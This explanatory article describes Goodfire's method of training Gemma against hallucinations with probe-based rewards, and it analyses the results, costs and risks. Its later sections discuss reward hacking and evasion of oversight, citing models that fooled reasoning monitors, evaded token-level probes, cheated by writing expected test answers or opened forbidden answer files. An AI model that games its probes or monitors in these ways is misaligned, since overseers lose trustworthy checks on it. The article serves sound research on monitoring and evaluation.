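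The training method is reinforcement learning. The model produces several outputs, a grader gives each one a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This works well for mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. Checking a claim about a court case requires web searches, which would be slow and expensive for the nearly 12 million outputs Gemma produced during training.

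### Four probes

Gemma wrote four answers to each LongFact++ prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, extracted about 65 claims from each answer and checked each claim twice with web search. If the two checks disagreed, the claim counted as unverifiable. Of nearly five million claims, 65% were supported, 23% were unsupported, and the rest were unverifiable. Only unsupported claims count as hallucinations here, whereas Obeso and colleagues also included unverifiable ones.

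The localization probe finds the claims by predicting whether each token belongs to the same claim as the one before it. It is a small four-layer transformer that reads hidden states from layer 20 of Gemma's 48 layers. The classification probe then reads all the tokens of a claim, at layers 20 and 30, and gives one probability that the claim is hallucinated. Its AUROC was 0.94 when Gemini supplied the claim boundaries.

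The Goodfire team found this split critical for catching a high share of hallucinations, but published no scores for a single probe that does both jobs. Splitting should help because a probe that scores single tokens has to learn both which words form a claim and whether the claim is false, from data in which most tokens are ordinary words. Once the boundaries are known, the classification probe only has to distinguish false claims from true ones, and it can use the whole claim to do so. The next stage of training also needs an exact piece of text for the model to reconsider.

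The classification probe uses attention pooling, as CH-Wang and colleagues did for grounding errors, because the token that reveals a hallucination varies from claim to claim. In an invented citation, it might be the author, the journal or the year. The study doesn't compare this probe with a linear one, so it doesn't show that attention pooling was necessary.

Two more attention probes score how the model responds to a flagged claim. The retraction probe estimates whether the model has withdrawn the part that was wrong, and the correction probe estimates whether it has replaced the error with something true. Their labels came from Gemini's verdicts on about 660,000 attempts by the untrained model. Gemini judged 69% of the retractions successful but only 15% of the corrections.

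### One training episode

In one published example, the model wrote that the European Commission blocked Siemens from buying Alstom's rail-signalling business in 2005. The Commission actually blocked the merger in 2019.

During training, a frozen copy of the original Gemma processes such an answer by forced decoding, and the localization and classification probes run on the copy's hidden states. If a claim scores at least 0.7, the model in training gets a new prompt with the answer so far and the flagged claim. The prompt presents the answer as a student's work and offers three choices, which are to maintain the claim, retract it or correct it. The model reasons briefly, picks one, and writes a short continuation of the answer, which the study calls an intervention. In the Siemens example, a correction would have had to give the right year. The model retracted the claim instead, writing that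 it knew of no such blocked deal in 2005 and that the reader should check.

The model makes 32 attempts for each flagged claim. The frozen Gemma, prompted to act as a judge, screens out attempts that are unreadable, vague or refer to "the student". The probes then score the remaining ones. With c for the correction probe's probability of success and r for the retraction probe's, the rewards are

correction: c

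retraction: 0.65 × (r − λ)

where both c and r − λ are limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. A correction that isn't specific enough gets at most 0.65. Retractions get less because they are easier to learn, and a model that only ever retracted would be of little use. The number λ starts at 0 and changes at each step by 0.2 × (share of retractions − 0.4), so retracting becomes less rewarding whenever retractions exceed 40%.

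Suppose λ is 0.1. A correction with c = 0.8 gets a reward of 0.8, and a retraction with r = 0.9 gets 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52. An unreadable attempt gets −0.2. If the average over the 32 attempts is 0.3, their advantages A, or rewards minus the average, are 0.5, 0.22 and −0.5. Leaving aside some refinements, each attempt y changes the weights in the direction

A · ∇ log π(y)

where π(y) is the probability that the model gives to the attempt, and the gradient ∇ is the direction that raises its logarithm fastest. A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. A penalty on KL divergence keeps the model close to an earlier copy of itself. The team made 360 such updates, each based on 32,768 attempts.

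These rewards apply only to the interventions, which average about 180 tokens, and not to the original answer, so any improvement in the model's ordinary writing is a side effect.

The published rules also give no positive reward for maintaining a claim, even a true one that the probe wrongly flagged. Before training, the model maintained such claims 29% to 44% of the time, depending on the run, and afterward it almost never did.

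### Where the 58% comes from

The trained model, running as part of a complete system, hallucinated 58% less than the original on 999 new prompts. In this system, probes monitor the answer as the model writes it, and whenever they flag a claim, the model produces 32 possible interventions. A majority vote decides whether to correct, retract or maintain the claim, and the reward probes pick the best intervention of that kind. The system inserts it into the answer, and the model continues writing from there.

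The untrained model wrote 17.5 hallucinated claims per answer. Training alone lowered this to 15.8, a reduction of 10%. When the system inserted interventions, the model wrote 9.6, a further reduction of 35 percentage points. The monitor caught 5.4 of these, and the interventions resolved 3.1. But the model also withdrew or changed 0.9 correct claims that the monitor had wrongly flagged, and the team counts each of these as a new error. Correcting flagged claims therefore removed a net 2.2 errors per answer, a further 13 percentage points. That leaves 7.4 errors, more than half of them hallucinations that the monitor missed.

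The table breaks down the reduction, in percentage points, for four versions of the system. The single-attempt rows come from applying the study's formulas to its published counts and success rates, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Interventions | Changed writing | Effect of inserting | Resolved claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Inserted, best of 32 | 10 | 35 | 13 | 58 |
| Trained | Inserted, single attempt | 10 | 35 | 12 | 57 |
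| Trained | Kept separate, single attempt | 10 | 0 | 21 | 31 |
| Untrained | Inserted, single attempt | 0 | 26 | 5 | 31 |

The monitor reduces hallucinations far more than the 32 attempts, which add only about one percentage point. Without the monitor, the trained model achieves only the 10% reduction. With the monitor, the untrained model reached a 31% reduction, the same as the trained model when its interventions stayed outside the answer. With interventions inserted into the answer and a single attempt, training raised the reduction from 31% to 57%.

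Inserted interventions probably help in two ways. A model that has just withdrawn an invented study won't go on to describe the study's findings, and seeing its own corrections may make it more careful. The model also makes fewer claims per answer (59.1 compared with 63.6), but the share of claims that are hallucinated still falls by about 55%, so making fewer claims explains only a little of the reduction.

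Goodfire also tried ordinary fine-tuning on the data for the two reward probes. The number of training steps matched the roughly 176,000 interventions that Gemini had judged successful. Hallucinations fell by 39% when interventions were inserted, but the model's ordinary writing did not improve. This was a single run, but it suggests that reinforcement learning added something that imitating good examples did not.

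The model corrected 22% of the hallucinations that the monitor caught, retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. The corrections tend to be vague. Twenty randomly chosen examples included seven corrections that Gemini accepted, and in most of these the model replaced an invented detail with a general statement. For instance, it replaced a non-existent 1984 textbook by Leslie Valiant with the remark that he published his main contributions in research papers.

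Some retractions make answers worse. In the same 20 examples, the model denied knowing *Carlson v. Green* and questioned whether *Eisner v. Macomber* existed, though both are real Supreme Court cases. In about 3% of answers, an early mistaken intervention disrupted the rest of the answer. In one answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model first described the case, then said it did not know it, and then alternated between discussing the case and retracting what it had said.

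### The same grader for training and testing

The 58% figure is the reduction in hallucinations as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also supplied the labels for all four probes, using the same prompts and search tools. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of bad correction, the correction probe learns to reward it, training makes it more common, and the final test counts it as a success.

The Goodfire team acknowledges the overlap and reports that people checked more than 500 random examples with their own searches, but it doesn't report how often these checkers agreed with Gemini. Gemini also used web search, so its verdicts draw on evidence from outside the model. But a convincing test would have human checkers, or a model from another company, grade answers from before and after training without knowing which were which.

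The tests for side effects have gaps too. Gemini preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time, which is no clear difference, but these answers contained no interventions. The system that achieved the 58% result interrupts an answer about six times, and the study didn't test whether readers find that acceptable. The largest drop on standard benchmarks was two points, on MMLU. The MATH comparison is not very informative, because the team measured 23% for the original model, whose published score is 84%.

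### What the rewards cost

The study estimates that using Gemini as the grader for the first 300 updates would cost $344,064, based on 32,768 attempts per update and $35 per thousand searches. The probes and the judge cost $3,818 in processor time for the same number of attempts, about one-ninetieth as much per rewarded intervention.

The comparison leaves out the cost of training the probes. At the same price, and with one search per request, checking five million claims twice in batches of ten would cost about $35,000. Grading the 660,000 interventions would add about $23,000. With these costs included, the probes were only about six times cheaper for this run. The advantage grows if a developer reuses the probes in further runs. The Gemini estimate is also low because it covers only search fees. Goodfire's web page on *Features as Rewards* gives a cost of about $2,500 for all 360 updates,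 which is hard to reconcile with $3,818 for the rewards alone.

### Satisfying the probe instead of the facts

Many AI safety researchers object to training a model against a probe. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that optimising against such a tool eventually degrades it. The model could get a high reward without becoming more accurate, either by changing its hidden states so that the probe scores a false statement as true, or by writing the kinds of false statements that the probe already scores as true.

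Goodfire addresses this by reading the rewards from the frozen copy of Gemma. Training doesn't change the copy's hidden states, so changes in the trained model's own hidden states can't raise the reward. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden*, a review of research on this question, adds a more general argument from Taufeeque and colleagues. In the update formula, the reward only scales the gradient of the text's probability, and no gradient passes through the probe, so training can't directly optimize the hidden states to produce false probe scores.

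Neither argument rules out misleading text. The review points out that models have learned to fool monitors that read their written reasoning, even though no gradient passed through those monitors either. The reward probes can also go wrong in more ways than a linear probe can. The correction probe has about eight million weights, while a linear probe on the same hidden states has fewer than 4,000.

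The best evidence against this kind of deception is that Gemini's verdicts became more favourable with training. With interventions kept separate and a single attempt each, the model resolved 17% of the caught hallucinations before training and 52% afterwards. If it had only learned to exploit the probes, many of the supposed successes should have failed Gemini's search-based checks. Errors that Gemini and the probes share would still go undetected. A poor grader can even increase hallucination, as happened in an earlier version of the project when the team used Gemma's own written judgements as the reward.

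The team also tested whether the reward probes still work on the trained model's own hidden states. When they used probe scores to choose the best of 32 interventions, the model resolved about 55% of caught hallucinations with either the trained or the original model's states. The monitoring probes caught 61% of hallucinations after training and 62% before. A developer can therefore run the trained model without keeping the original in memory.

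However, choosing among 32 attempts helped much less after training. It raised the share of resolved hallucinations from 17% to 31% for the untrained model, but only from 52% to 55% for the trained one. Training may already have achieved most of the improvement possible with these probes, or the probes may have become worse at ranking the trained model's text. Comparing the average reward with Gemini's success rate throughout training would help distinguish these explanations. If the reward kept rising while the success rate stayed flat, that would suggest the model was exploiting the probes.

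Probes have failed in experiments on other behaviour. According to the review, Taufeeque and colleagues trained models on a task that rewarded them for writing a test's expected answer directly into the code. The AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, even though the reward did not use the probes. A new probe trained on examples from that task still detected the cheating perfectly. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) lists further failures and attributes some of them to narrow training data.

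Gupta and Jenner, also cited in the review, rewarded models for producing harmful text that a probe did not detect. The models learned to evade probes that score single tokens, but attention probes remained robust. The review suggests that Goodfire's task is safer because the model can easily find an honest strategy, which is to state what it knows and otherwise admit ignorance. This explains successful retractions better than successful corrections, since a model can always express doubt but can't supply a fact it never learned.

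Training on probe scores may also leave developers without an independent way to check the model afterwards. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that this line of research could be very helpful for safety. A reply to the post objects that researchers need to keep interpretability tools out of training so that they can serve as a held-out test. For hallucinations, a developer could partly address this objection by reserving some probes, trained on different layers and labels, for evaluation only.

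### Later work

The review mentions one reproduction of the method, which Goodfire ran itself on its training platform, Silico. This shows the company can repeat its own procedure, but a reproduction by an outside group with a different grader would be a stronger test.

Other researchers use reinforcement learning to reduce hallucinations. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes several such methods, including TruthRL, which gives different rewards for correct answers, hallucinations and expressions of uncertainty. According to the paper, existing methods largely depend on external knowledge to detect errors. Goodfire's method needs external knowledge only when Gemini labels the data for the probes.

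Internal signals have also served as rewards for other tasks. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reward Signal for RL* reports that Qwen3.5-4B improved from 64% to 83% on school mathematics when training rewarded certain internal features at each token as well as correct final answers. Rewarding the same features once per solution gave 76%. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes a Goodfire follow-up from November 2026 that uses probe signals to discourage cheating, such as opening an answer file the model was told to leave alone. Goodfire has tested this method only on models about 1/300th the size of the largest systems.
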